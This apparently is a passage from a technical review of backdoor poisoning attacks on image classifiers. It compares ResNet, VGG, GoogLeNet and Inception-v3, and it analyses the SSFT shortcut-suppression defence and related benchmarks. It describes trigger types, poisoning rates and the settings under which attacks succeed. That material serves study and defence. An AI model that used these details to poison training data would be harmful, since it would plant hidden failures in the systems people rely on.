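Papers on this subject use "shortcut" for both connections and features. A shortcut connection is part of the network's architecture, while a shortcut feature is an easily learned cue that predicts the label but isn't what the task is about, such as a patch that always appears with the label "speed limit". Networks can learn shortcut features without shortcut connections. VGG-19 has no shortcut connections, yet Li and colleagues' 3×3 square had an ASR of 100% on it.

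In *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) switch from one meaning of "shortcut" to the other. They chose to study skip connections because they think these connections help a network learn "shortcuts", and triggers are easy to learn as shortcuts. The paper they cite for this is about attacks on trained networks, and it uses "shortcuts" to mean the connections themselves.

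Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, also write that backdoors tend to form "shortcut connections" between trigger and label, but they mean learned associations. Their experiment still shows that a shallow route can learn triggers quickly. They gave a 16-layer residual network a separate branch, with two convolutional layers, that ran straight from the image to the classifier. During training, they averaged the two branches' outputs to get the prediction. Under five attacks, the small branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network in the first epochs.

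The added branch has its own filters, so it isn't a shortcut connection like ResNet's. But the most direct route through ResNet-18 has only four convolutions, and the experiment makes it plausible that such a route could learn a trigger early. The backdoor might not stay there, though. Zhu and colleagues built a defence that discards the small branch after training, and it worked only with extra training objectives that pushed the two branches apart. Without them, the attack success rate under BadNets was still 99.9%.

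A network doesn't always learn the trigger first. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues tracked PreAct-ResNet18 during training and found that the error usually fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. Under BadNets, the error on poisoned images fell more slowly, although the final attack success rate was high. They suggest that random changes to the training images disrupt BadNets' small patch.

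### Weakening the shortcuts during and after training

Yang and colleagues tested the role of the connections directly on ResNet-18 by multiplying the shortcut by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

output = F(x) + γx

A γ of 1 gives the ordinary network, and a γ of 0 removes the shortcut.

In the first test, Yang and colleagues weakened all the shortcuts during training on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Even small values of γ, which weaken the shortcuts most, had almost no effect on ASR or clean accuracy. They concluded that a backdoor can also form in other parts of the network. This is consistent with attacks working on VGG, which has no shortcuts. They describe the change as a reduction of the gradients, but the formula also weakens the forward signal, so a network with γ close to 0 is almost the same as He and colleagues' plain control. The negative result is therefore the most relevant evidence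 on whether shortcuts help a network learn a backdoor.

The test could have missed a moderate effect, because nearly any network learns these triggers at the paper's usual poisoning rate of 5%. Differences in how easily networks learn them would be more likely to appear when only a few images carry the trigger. Yang and colleagues also describe this result only in words.

In the second test, Yang and colleagues trained the network normally, then weakened the shortcuts one block at a time. In some blocks, this lowered the attack success rate faster than the clean accuracy, most clearly in blocks 2.1 and 3.1. If the labels follow the usual software numbering, these are the second blocks of the second and third stages, whose shortcuts pass their input on unchanged. The same blocks stood out under both BadNets and WaNet, so the researchers attribute the pattern to the architecture and the training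 data rather than the trigger.

The two results are compatible. A network trained with weak shortcuts learns to send the trigger's signal through its layers, while one trained with normal shortcuts comes to rely on them and fails without them. The second test can therefore show which route a particular trained network uses, but not whether shortcuts made the backdoor easier to learn.

### Turning the finding into a defence

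Yang and colleagues' defence, shortcut suppression with fine-tuning (SSFT), is for a defender who has received a suspicious network and has some clean images but doesn't know the attacker's trigger. To find the critical block, the defender makes a substitute poisoned dataset, retrains the network on it, and weakens each block's shortcut in turn to see where the ASR drops most sharply. The defender then removes that block's shortcut from the original network and fine-tunes the block on the clean images.

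The researchers tested SSFT on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They fine-tuned for ten epochs on clean images equal to 10% of the training set. Their version of Blended uses only a 3×3 patch. They also included the label-consistent attack, which puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so no label is wrong. The table gives clean accuracy first and ASR second.

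| Dataset and attack | No defence | Suppression only | Fine-tuning the block only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 92.0% / 97.0% | 14.3% / 0% | 91.8% / 96.7% | 89.1% / 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 90.9% / 83.1% | 21.6% / 0% | 91.7% / 55.9% | 88.6% / 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 92.2% / 100% | 18.7% / 0% | 92.1% / 99.3% | 89.9% / 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 91.5% / 96.8% | 12.8% / 0% | 91.1% / 93.5% | 88.8% / 0.4% |
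| GTSRB, BadNets | 98.3% / 95.4% | 97.6% / 0.65% | 98.3% / 95.1% | 99.6% / 0.3% |
| GTSRB, Blended | 98.7% / 87.5% | 88.0% / 25.1% | 99.5% / 59.7% | 99.5% / 0.2% |
| GTSRB, label-consistent | 96.8% / 66.4% | 88.4% / 6.4% | 99.5% / 88.4% | 99.6% / 6.0% |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 96.4% / 77.5% | 22.4% / 0% | 99.2% / 45.1% | 99.4% / 9.7% |

The combination reduced the ASR to below 10% in every case. Clean accuracy fell by two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and did not fall on GTSRB. Weakening the shortcut to a γ below 0.1 worked about as well as removing it. Larger values made the defence less effective, since it then amounts to ordinary fine-tuning.

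### A trigger path or a broken network?

These results have two possible explanations. The trigger's signal may travel along the critical shortcut, so removing the shortcut blocks the signal. Alternatively, removing the shortcut may damage the network so badly that it loses most of what it learned, and fine-tuning on clean images then restores object recognition but not the backdoor.

On CIFAR-10, general damage is the simpler explanation. An ASR of 0% means little when clean accuracy is 14%, because a network that assigned every image to the same non-target class would also have an ASR of 0%, with a clean accuracy of 10%. Suppression alone left clean accuracy between 13% and 22% for all four attacks.

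A collapse of this kind is not surprising. Without the shortcut, the running sum of earlier blocks' results can reach later layers only through F, which training has shaped to produce a correction to that sum, not to replace it. Later layers therefore receive the correction without the sum. Veit and colleagues instead deleted a block's layers and kept its shortcut, which also removes half of the network's paths but loses only one correction.

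SSFT's method of choosing the block doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. It selects for the sharpest drop in ASR without requiring clean accuracy to hold up, so it could choose a block whose removal breaks the whole network.

Other defences removed the backdoor without touching the shortcuts. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal responses. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 0.9%, with a clean accuracy of 90.7%, while fine-tuning all the layers left the ASR at 96.3%. But in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), ordinary fine-tuning of a PreAct-ResNet18 reduced the ASR from 93.8% to 1.7%, using only 5% clean data. The failure of plain fine-tuning in one study is therefore weak evidence that the shortcut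 must be removed.

The GTSRB results are much better evidence for a trigger path. Under BadNets, removing one shortcut reduced the ASR from 95.4% to 0.65% before any fine-tuning, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. The network still recognised traffic signs almost perfectly, so general damage can't explain the drop in ASR. The label-consistent attack supports the same conclusion less clearly, because the ASR fell by 60 percentage points but clean accuracy also fell by eight. WaNet does not fit the pattern, since clean accuracy fell to 22.4%.

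Even the BadNets result does not necessarily show that the trigger used the shortcut more than other features did. Removing the shortcut might have weakened many signals slightly, and the trigger might have failed first because it only narrowly outweighed the evidence for the true class. Yang and colleagues did not check this by weakening the same block's layers instead until clean accuracy fell by the same 0.6 points. If the ASR remained high in that test, it would suggest that the shortcut specifically matters.

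### Halving the gradients instead

*TrojanZoo* halved the gradient each time it passed through a shortcut and left the forward signal unchanged. The test used IMC, an attack that adjusts the trigger pattern and the network's weights together and therefore requires control over training. Halving the gradient slightly raised the attack success rate (ASR), especially for the smallest triggers, which were 2×2 pixels.

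Halving the gradients through the shortcuts made the attack stronger, which suggests that they were not the main way the network learned the trigger. *TrojanZoo* calls the improvement marginal and attributes it to strengthening other parts of the gradient. IMC was also one of the attacks whose success hardly varied between architectures in the benchmark, so it is a poor test of how ordinary poisoning depends on design.

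Research on adversarial examples suggests the opposite by analogy. Adversarial examples are images with small changes, calculated from a trained network's gradients, that cause a wrong prediction without any backdoor. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reduced the gradients through the layers of a ResNet so that the shortcuts contributed relatively more. The resulting images were better at fooling other networks. With ResNet-34 as the source, their success rate against an Inception-v3 network rose from 24% to 43%. Yang and colleagues cite this paper for their claim about shortcuts. But its attack uses gradients to alter an image's pixels after training, while poisoning uses them to alter weights during training, so the result is not evidence about poisoning.

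### The backdoor activation ratio

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues looked for the trigger's signal inside the networks. They defined the backdoor activation ratio (BAR), which they calculated for each layer using a set of images, half of them with the trigger. For each neuron, they found the k images that activated it most strongly and calculated the share that carried the trigger. The layer's BAR is the highest share among its neurons.

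For example, if k is 100, a neuron that doesn't respond to the trigger will have about 50 triggered images among its top 100, a share of 0.5. A neuron that responds mainly to the trigger might have 98, and one such neuron is enough to give the layer a BAR of 0.98. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the highest share will usually be somewhat above 0.5 by chance, so wide and narrow layers are not perfectly comparable.

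Wu and colleagues calculated the BAR for five attacks at a 1% poisoning rate on VGG19-BN and on two convolutional networks with shortcuts, PreAct-ResNet18 and the newer ConvNeXt-tiny. The BAR was fairly stable across datasets and attacks in the two networks with shortcuts, but in VGG19-BN it varied widely and was sometimes very low even in the last layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that residual connections may amplify the backdoor's activation as it passes through the network, but they call their observations preliminary.

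The BAR closely followed the ASR, which was generally lower on VGG19-BN for the three attacks with sample-specific triggers. This limits what the BAR can explain, because few neurons will respond to a trigger the network has not learned, whatever the reason for the failure. A low BAR in VGG's last layers could mean that the trigger's signal was lost before it reached them, or that the early layers never learned to detect the trigger.

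The networks differ in much more than their shortcuts. VGG19-BN shrinks its feature maps with max pooling, while PreAct-ResNet18 uses convolutions with stride 2. ConvNeXt-tiny has larger filters than either and a different type of normalisation. Any of these differences could affect how well a network learns a faint trigger.

Research on model inversion, an attack that reconstructs training images from a trained network, shows how to separate the effect of shortcuts from that of the rest of the design. *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports attack accuracies of 49% to 56% on VGG and 83% to 91% on architectures with shortcuts. This comparison has the same weakness as the one in *BackdoorBench*, but the researchers also removed the shortcuts from individual stages of the same network and found that the shortcuts strengthened the attack.

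One way to test whether shortcuts affect backdoors would be to train ResNet-18 and the same network without shortcuts on the same poisoned images, at poisoning rates low enough that the attack sometimes fails. At 18 layers the two networks reach nearly the same clean accuracy, so a consistent gap in attack success rate would be strong evidence that the shortcuts themselves affect the backdoor.

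## Inception: parallel filters of several sizes

An Inception network, like a ResNet, gives a signal several routes through each block. The routes run in parallel through filters of different sizes, and the block keeps their results in separate channels instead of adding them. This might help a network detect triggers of several sizes, but it might also confine a trigger's signal to one route, where a defender could cut it off.

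Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced the design in *Going deeper with convolutions*. An ensemble of seven GoogLeNet networks, which use this design, won the 2014 ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from the ensemble's five top-scoring classes for 6.67% of test images, compared with 7.32% for VGG. GoogLeNet is also much smaller than VGG. The version in PyTorch, a widely used software library, has 6.6 million parameters (*Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet*), compared with 138 million for VGG-16.

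GoogLeNet begins with ordinary convolutions and pooling. Nine Inception modules follow, then global average pooling and a single fully connected layer.

### Inside one module

Each module sends the same input through four branches. The first has only 1×1 filters, which combine the channels at a single position. The second uses 3×3 filters, the third uses 5×5 filters, and the fourth takes the maximum over each 3×3 window. All operations use stride 1 and enough padding to keep the width and height unchanged, so the module can concatenate the four outputs by stacking their channels.

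Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that features which occur together usually lie close together in the image, so small filters can cover most combinations and fewer large filters can cover the rest. They chose the filter sizes 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 mainly for convenience.

Large filters take a lot of computation when the input has many channels, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches begin with 1×1 filters that reduce the number of channels. The pooling branch has 1×1 filters after the pooling step, because pooling doesn't change the number of channels and the total would otherwise grow with every module. The table shows the first module, 3a, which receives 192 channels on a 28×28 map, and its counts leave out biases.

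| Branch | Layers | Output channels | Weights | Weights without 1×1 reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 64 filters of 1×1 | 64 | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| 3×3 | 96 of 1×1, then 128 of 3×3 | 128 | 129,024 | 221,184 |
| 5×5 | 16 of 1×1, then 32 of 5×5 | 32 | 15,872 | 153,600 |
| Pooling | 3×3 maximum, then 32 of 1×1 | 32 | 6,144 | 0 |
| Total | | 256 | 163,328 | 387,072 |

In the 5×5 branch, the reduction uses 192 × 16 = 3,072 weights and the large filters use 25 × 16 × 32 = 12,800, for a total of 15,872. The same 32 filters would need 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights if applied directly to all 192 channels, almost ten times as many. Without any 1×1 reductions, the module would also produce 416 channels instead of 256, since the pooling branch would pass on all 192 input channels.

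The channel reductions limit what each branch can detect. In module 3a, a trigger's signal reaches the 5×5 filters only if at least one of their 16 reduced channels preserves it. The 3×3 filters receive 96, so more channels could preserve the signal.

### Concatenation and addition

Where a ResNet block computes F(x) + x, an Inception module places the outputs of its branches next to each other:

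y = [B₁(x), B₂(x), B₃(x), B₄(x)]

A ResNet block adds its shortcut to the output of its convolutional layers, so later layers receive only the sum and cannot separate the two contributions. An Inception module concatenates its branches' outputs, which keeps each branch in its own channels. In module 3a, the first 64 channels come from the 1×1 branch, the next 128 from the 3×3 branch, the next 32 from the 5×5 branch, and the last 32 from the pooling branch. If a trigger affected only the 5×5 branch's channels, a defender could set those 32 channels to zero and leave the other 224 unchanged.

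The separation lasts only until the next module, where each 1×1 filter takes all 256 channels as input. A signal that left one module through the 5×5 branch can therefore enter any branch of the next. With four branches in each of nine modules, GoogLeNet has 4⁹ = 262,144 routes, compared with 256 in ResNet-18. Every GoogLeNet route passes through learned filters in each module, whereas a ResNet's unchanged shortcuts bypass the layers of a block. Even the most direct route through GoogLeNet includes the three early convolutions and nine 1×1 convolutions before the classifier.

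### How far features stay in one branch

In networks without backdoors, some features gather in one branch. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, sorted neurons in GoogLeNet by what activates them. In module 3a, all nine neurons that distinguish black and white from colour were in the 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the module's 256 channels. In the next module, 3b, all 30 neurons related to curves were in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the 480 channels. The researchers put the probability of the first pattern arising by chance below one in 10⁸, and of the second below one in 10²⁰.

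Filter size alone can't explain these patterns, because the 5×5 branches of two adjacent modules specialise differently, one in colour and the other in curves. Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop during training, in which a branch's first layer forms features that its second layer can use, and the second layer comes to rely on them. A trigger detector might form in one branch in the same way.

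Looking at individual neurons makes the branches seem more specialized than they are, however, because a network can represent one feature with a combination of neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe a layer's activity as a sum of a few features. Curve detectors were again among the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch of module 3b. But even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight there, and many features were spread over several branches, as were most features in the last module, 5b.

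Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied a similar method to the five modules in the middle of the network. In module 4d, colour features relied heavily on the 1×1 branch, while features for animal parts drew roughly 40% to 60% of their strength from the 5×5 branch. The paper also traced a chain of animal features through the 5×5 branches of three successive modules, so a signal can pass mainly through the same type of branch even though each module receives all the channels. These findings are based on selected examples rather than a full count.

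If trigger features behave like ordinary ones, silencing a branch would weaken many of them without removing them. The backdoor might still fail if it needed the full signal to outweigh the evidence for the true class.

### Filter sizes and trigger sizes

The idea that several filter sizes help with several trigger sizes would make sense if the filters worked directly on the image. In GoogLeNet they work on a map that two pooling layers and three convolutions have already processed. The receptive-field formula gives the following widths up to and inside the first module:

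| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Receptive field | Spacing between units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 7×7 | 2 | 7 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Pooling 1 | 3×3 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 1×1 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Convolution 3 | 3×3 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Pooling 2 | 3×3 | 2 | 27 | 8 |
| Module 3a, 1×1 branch | 1×1 | 1 | 27 | 8 |
| Module 3a, 3×3 branch | 3×3 | 1 | 43 | 8 |
| Module 3a, 5×5 branch | 5×5 | 1 | 59 | 8 |

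Each unit feeding the first module covers 27×27 pixels of the image. Since these units are eight pixels apart, any patch up to 20 pixels wide fits inside at least one unit's field, wherever it lies. All four branches then receive information about the whole patch, so even a 1×1 filter can respond to it. By the same calculation, 3×3 filters in module 3a guarantee that one unit covers the whole patch up to a width of 36 pixels, and 5×5 filters up to 52, so the choice between them affects this coverage only for patches 37 to 52 pixels wide.

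Pixels near the edge of a receptive field have little influence, so the layers before the first Inception module may detect only part of a patch 18 or 20 pixels wide. A larger filter in the module could then help combine the parts. This matters much less for a patch five pixels wide, which fits inside a single 7×7 filter in the first layer.

By the end of the network, a path that uses only the modules' 1×1 filters has a receptive field of 75 pixels, while one that always uses the 5×5 branch has a receptive field of 715. This range of sizes could matter for triggers spread over the whole image, such as Blended's overlay or WaNet's warping, though a stack of ordinary layers also covers large areas.

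### The 5×5 branch in PyTorch

In PyTorch's GoogLeNet, the branch that should have 5×5 filters has 3×3 filters, which a comment in the code calls "a known bug". Two of the four branches therefore have the same filter size and differ only in their numbers of channels. In module 3a, both have a receptive field of 43 pixels. The largest receptive field of the whole network is 379 pixels instead of 715, partly because one pooling window is also smaller than in the original.

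Abad and colleagues, who provide the most detailed trigger results for GoogLeNet, almost certainly used PyTorch's version. They used PyTorch's AlexNet, and they retrained GoogLeNet's batch normalisation layers, which the original network lacked but PyTorch's version has after every convolution. Their results are therefore poor evidence about 5×5 filters.

### Patch size and colour on GoogLeNet

Abad and colleagues adapted networks trained on ImageNet to new datasets that contained poisoned images. In GoogLeNet they retrained only the final fully connected layer and the batch normalisation layers, and kept all the convolutional filters fixed. Poisoning could therefore only strengthen or weaken existing channels and link them to the target class, so it could not create a new trigger detector in any branch.

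The CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to 128×128 pixels, and the square patches were 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width (about 5, 8 or 10 pixels). With a black patch in the top-right corner, GoogLeNet's ASR rose from around 10% to more than 80% as the patch grew. A network with no backdoor would score about 10%, so the attack with the smallest patch had probably failed completely. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.5% without poisoning to 92.2% at the highest poisoning rate, 2%.

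GoogLeNet was sensitive to the size of the patch despite having filters of several sizes, but the jump is not evidence of anything peculiar to Inception. ResNet-152, which has no parallel filters of different sizes, went from 40% to more than 90% when a black patch in another corner grew from 6% to 8%. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that larger triggers also speed up the learning of backdoors in logistic classifiers and support vector machines, which lack Inception's branches. A larger patch changes more of the input, which can help almost any classifier learn the backdoor.

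Colour could matter as much as size. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the smallest black patch in the top-right corner had an ASR of about 10%, while a white patch of the same size in the bottom-left corner reached almost 90%. These patches differed in position as well as colour, but Abad and colleagues report that small white patches also worked better than black ones when both were in the top-right corner. GoogLeNet could therefore learn a white trigger of about five pixels, so size alone doesn't explain why the black patch failed.

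The fixed filters are a likely explanation. ImageNet training had already determined how strongly each channel responds to a small white or black square, and the remaining layers could only use those responses. A network trained from scratch on poisoned images could learn a filter for the black patch. This explanation would also apply to other designs, and the experiments did not measure the channels' responses to each colour.

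The position of the patch also mattered. Small black and white patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 images failed on GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet. On Tiny ImageNet images enlarged to 224×224 pixels, patches in the corners mostly failed on all the networks. Even the largest of these was only about 18 pixels wide and would fit inside the receptive field of one unit before GoogLeNet's first module, so covering a whole patch is evidently not enough for a network to learn it as a trigger.

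### What the attention maps can locate

Abad and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which parts of an image contribute to the score for a chosen class. It weights each channel of a convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score and combines the channels into a heat map. They applied it to a successful attack that used a black patch of the largest size in the top-left corner of CIFAR-10 images, with a poisoning rate of 2%.

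A clean GoogLeNet's heat map highlighted the centre and centre-right of the image, whether or not the patch was present. The backdoored network's map was similar for clean images, but when the patch was present, the highlighted area shifted towards it. ResNet and VGG showed the same shift more clearly. The maps confirm that the backdoored network used the patch, but they combine channels from all the branches, so they can't show which branch carried the signal.

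### Inception-v3's narrower filters

Later Inception networks rely less on large filters. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) presented Inception-v3, which takes 299×299-pixel images and has just under 25 million parameters, in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. They replaced each 5×5 filter with two successive 3×3 layers, the same substitution that VGG makes. This saves 28% of the weights if the number of channels stays the same.

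Inception-v3 splits square filters into strips in the middle of the network, where its feature maps are 17×17. A 1×7 filter followed by a 7×1 filter covers the same 7×7 area with 14 weights instead of 49. The split worked badly in early layers but well on maps between 12 and 20 positions wide.

A 1×7 filter on the 17×17 map is shaped like a strip, but it doesn't match the outline of a thin line, such as the one in Koffas's experiments on a small VGG-like network. Neighbouring positions on the map are 16 pixels apart in the image, so the filter combines information from a band roughly a hundred pixels long or longer, while a thin line may be only one or two pixels thick.

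Small patches reach Inception-v3's modules in much the same form as in GoogLeNet. The layers listed in the paper give a receptive field of 47 pixels before the first module, so any patch up to 40 pixels wide fits inside one unit's field. PyTorch's version differs from the published design, as does its GoogLeNet, which lacks the 5×5 filters it should have. In *Inception Block Implementation*, a discussion on PyTorch's forum, users point out that the library's Inception-v3 code still has a 5×5 filter in one type of module, although the paper replaced it.

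### Auxiliary classifiers and poisoned labels

GoogLeNet has two extra classifiers during training, attached to modules 4a and 4d. Szegedy and colleagues added them because they feared that gradients from the final output would be too weak by the time they reached the early layers. Each extra classifier predicts the same classes as the main one, and its error counts with a weight of 0.3:

total error = main error + 0.3 × (error at 4a + error at 4d)

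The network discards both classifiers after training.

If someone trains GoogLeNet from scratch on poisoned data, all three classifiers learn from the attacker's false labels. Training the classifier at module 4a favors trigger features that are usable after only three modules, which could help a backdoor form early. This classifier also flattens a 4×4 map, so it can use a patch's position directly, as VGG's classifier can. The filters it helped to train would remain after it is removed.

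Tests on clean data suggest that any such effect would be small. In a 2015 paper, Szegedy and colleagues found that the extra classifiers made almost no difference early in training and raised accuracy slightly near the end. Removing the lower one did no harm. They concluded that these classifiers mainly act as regularisers, meaning they discourage overfitting. Many backdoor experiments would not reveal an effect anyway, because PyTorch removes the extra classifiers by default when it loads the pretrained GoogLeNet.

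### The missing branch experiment

Searches of arXiv found no experiment that removes or isolates a branch in a backdoored Inception network, so whether a trigger's signal stays in one branch is an open question. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tests its attack on InceptionNeXt, a recent descendant of Inception with parallel filters, and on other designs. But an attack's success on a whole network doesn't show what each branch does.

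There is also little evidence from medical imaging, where researchers often adapt networks trained on ordinary photographs. Searches of arXiv and PubMed found no study that poisons the training data of an Inception-v3 model for medical images. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* attacks Inception-v3 classifiers for skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays, but it uses adversarial perturbations instead of poisoning. One fixed pattern still causes errors on many images, much as a static trigger does.

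GoogLeNet's last module would be an easy place to start testing how each branch contributes to a backdoor. Its four branches supply 384, 384, 128 and 128 channels, and the final layer computes a weighted sum of the 1,024 channel averages. The target class's score is therefore exactly the sum of one contribution from each branch, plus a constant. An experimenter could compare these contributions for the same image with and without the trigger to calculate how much the trigger raises the score through each branch, without changing the network.

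In earlier modules, the experimenter would need to intervene, for example by replacing one branch's channels with their average values on clean images. Setting them to zero could disrupt the whole network, as removing a shortcut did in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Because branches differ greatly in size, the experimenter would also need to replace the same number of channels from the other branches for comparison. A much larger fall in ASR for one branch, with clean accuracy nearly unchanged, would be good evidence that the trigger depends on that branch.

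To test the effect of filter size, an experimenter could train PyTorch's GoogLeNet and a corrected copy with real 5×5 filters on the same poisoned images. Both would have to start from random weights, because the poisoned data could not shape the branches if their filters were fixed. Trigger patches between 37 and 52 pixels wide would be the most informative, because only at those widths does the correction let a single unit in the first module cover the whole trigger.

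## Which design learns a poisoned trigger most easily

The most vulnerable design varies between published comparisons. Five studies measure how well attacks work on both VGG and ResNet. VGG was harder to backdoor than ResNet in three of them and easier in one. In the fifth, the order depended on the trigger. Only one of the five includes an Inception network, GoogLeNet. It was usually harder to backdoor than VGG and easier than AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012.

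Three of the studies are the *TrojanZoo* benchmark and the benchmarks by Abad and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) noticed a difference between the two families while testing a defence. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied networks that many parties train together.

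| Study | Networks | Training | Attacks | Poisoning rate | Most to least vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TrojanZoo* | ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, VGG-13 | All layers; the attacker controls training | Eight, including BadNets | 1% for BadNets | ResNet, DenseNet, VGG; little difference for three attacks |
| Tran and colleagues | A small ResNet, a VGG | All layers, from random weights | Single pixels and small shapes | 0.5% or 1% | ResNet, VGG |
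| Abad and colleagues | VGG-19, ResNet-152, GoogLeNet, AlexNet | Pretrained, with most layers frozen | BadNets, SSBA, WaNet | 0.5% to 2% | VGG, then ResNet and GoogLeNet, then AlexNet |
| Wu and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny | Each network's basic training settings | BadNets, Blended, SSBA, WaNet, BppAttack | 0.1% to 10% across the benchmark | BadNets: VGG first. Blended: about equal. Other three: VGG generally last |
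| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16, a vision transformer | Shared among 100 parties | A faint fractal pattern | 5% to about 12% | ResNet and DenseNet, then VGG and the transformer |

DenseNet is a convolutional design in which each layer of a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which to combine, instead of sliding filters across the image.

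### Networks trained in full

When training adjusts every layer, ResNet often learns a trigger more easily than VGG. In the simplest example, Tran and colleagues trained both designs from random weights on CIFAR-10. To poison the training data, they added 250 or 500 triggered images of one class, such as planes, labelled as another, such as birds. The trigger was a single coloured pixel or a small X or L. They counted a backdoor as installed if the network gave the false label to about 90% of triggered test images from the original class.

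With 250 images, 12 of the 18 ResNet backdoors reached 90%, and only two fell well short, at 74.2% and 83.3%. On VGG, 250 images were often too few, so Tran and colleagues give VGG results only for 500. The first VGG backdoor in their table still reached only 83.5%, while apparently the same backdoor reached 89.8% on ResNet. They describe 250 and 500 images as poisoning rates of 5% and 10% because they compare the added images with the 5,000 images of the target class. As a share of the whole training set, the rates are 0.5% and 1%.

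*TrojanZoo* also ranks ResNet above VGG on CIFAR-10, with DenseNet between them, but its attackers do more than poison data. Its version of BadNets retrains a clean network and puts some triggered images in every batch, which an attacker who can only poison the data cannot do. Mixing the triggered images into the whole dataset instead lowered the ASR of BadNets from 72.4% to 59.3%.

*TrojanZoo* attributes its ranking to the extra connections in ResNet and DenseNet, which could carry a trigger's signal forward. But the networks' clean accuracy follows the same order, at 95.4% for ResNet-18, 93.8% for DenseNet-121 and 92.4% for VGG-13. A network that learns ordinary features better may also learn a trigger better, so the comparison can't show whether the connections are responsible.

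### Patches and sample-specific triggers

A network that learns one type of trigger more easily than other networks can learn another type less easily. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, BadNets worked especially well on VGG19-BN, and Blended worked about equally well on all three networks. SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image, were generally less successful on VGG19-BN than on the two networks with residual connections.

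VGG19-BN also had the lowest clean accuracy of the three networks on every dataset except GTSRB. The gap was widest on Tiny ImageNet, where VGG19-BN reached 44.9%, compared with 57.8% for PreAct-ResNet18 and 66.1% for ConvNeXt-tiny. A weaker network overall might miss subtle triggers, but this doesn't explain why BadNets did so well on VGG19-BN.

Wu and colleagues suggest that residual connections amplify the backdoor's signal, but direct tests of the shortcuts support this only weakly. Pooling could also explain both halves of the result. VGG's max pooling preserves isolated strong responses, such as those to a small patch. SSBA and WaNet make slight changes across the whole image, so the evidence for the trigger is spread over many positions. PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt average their final feature maps, which combines these weak responses, while max pooling keeps only the largest.

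The Blended attack doesn't fit this explanation easily, because its pattern also covers the whole image but it worked about equally well on every network. However, its pattern is the same on every image, so a network can learn a fixed template for it. Training VGG19-BN with average pooling instead of max pooling would show whether the pooling matters.

Only SSBA tests ordinary poisoning with a sample-specific trigger. WaNet and BppAttack both require control over training, so their results also depend on how each network responds to a modified training procedure.

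### When every attack succeeds

A comparison can reveal a difference only if the attack sometimes fails. Suppose one network needs 100 poisoned images to learn a trigger reliably and another needs 200. Poisoning 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set takes 2,500 images, so both networks would have an ASR near 100%. With 50 images, the attack might fail on both. The difference would be clear only at poisoning rates between about 0.2% and 0.4%.

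Strong attacks have the same effect as high poisoning rates. Three of the attacks in *TrojanZoo* were insensitive to network design. Two of them were Latent Backdoor, which trains the network to represent triggered images in the same way as images of the target class, and IMC, which adjusts the trigger and the weights together. Both had an ASR of 100% in the benchmark's main CIFAR-10 test, even though the 3×3 patch was 80% transparent. *TrojanZoo* attributes the insensitivity to their optimisation methods, but when the ASR is already 100%, no network can have a higher one.

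The third of these attacks, ESB, adds a separate module to detect the trigger, so the original network's layers matter little. In the test with the transparent patch, its ASR was only 10.3%, about what a clean network would score on ten classes. Comparing designs at that level would also show no difference.

Many papers that test both families use settings that make the attack easy. Li and colleagues, who introduced SSBA, used ResNet-18 for their main experiments, with a poisoning rate of 10% (10,000 triggered images in their ImageNet subset), and VGG-16 for additional ones. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, a 3×3 square had an ASR of 100% on both VGG-19 and ResNet-34. Results like this show that an attack works on more than one design, but they are weak evidence of which design learns it more easily.

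The sharpest conflict in the table is between Tran and colleagues, who found VGG harder to backdoor than ResNet, and Abad and colleagues, who found it easier. The poisoning rate does not explain this conflict, because both studies tested small patches on CIFAR-10 with as few as 250 poisoned images. One major difference is which layers they trained.

### Networks with frozen filters

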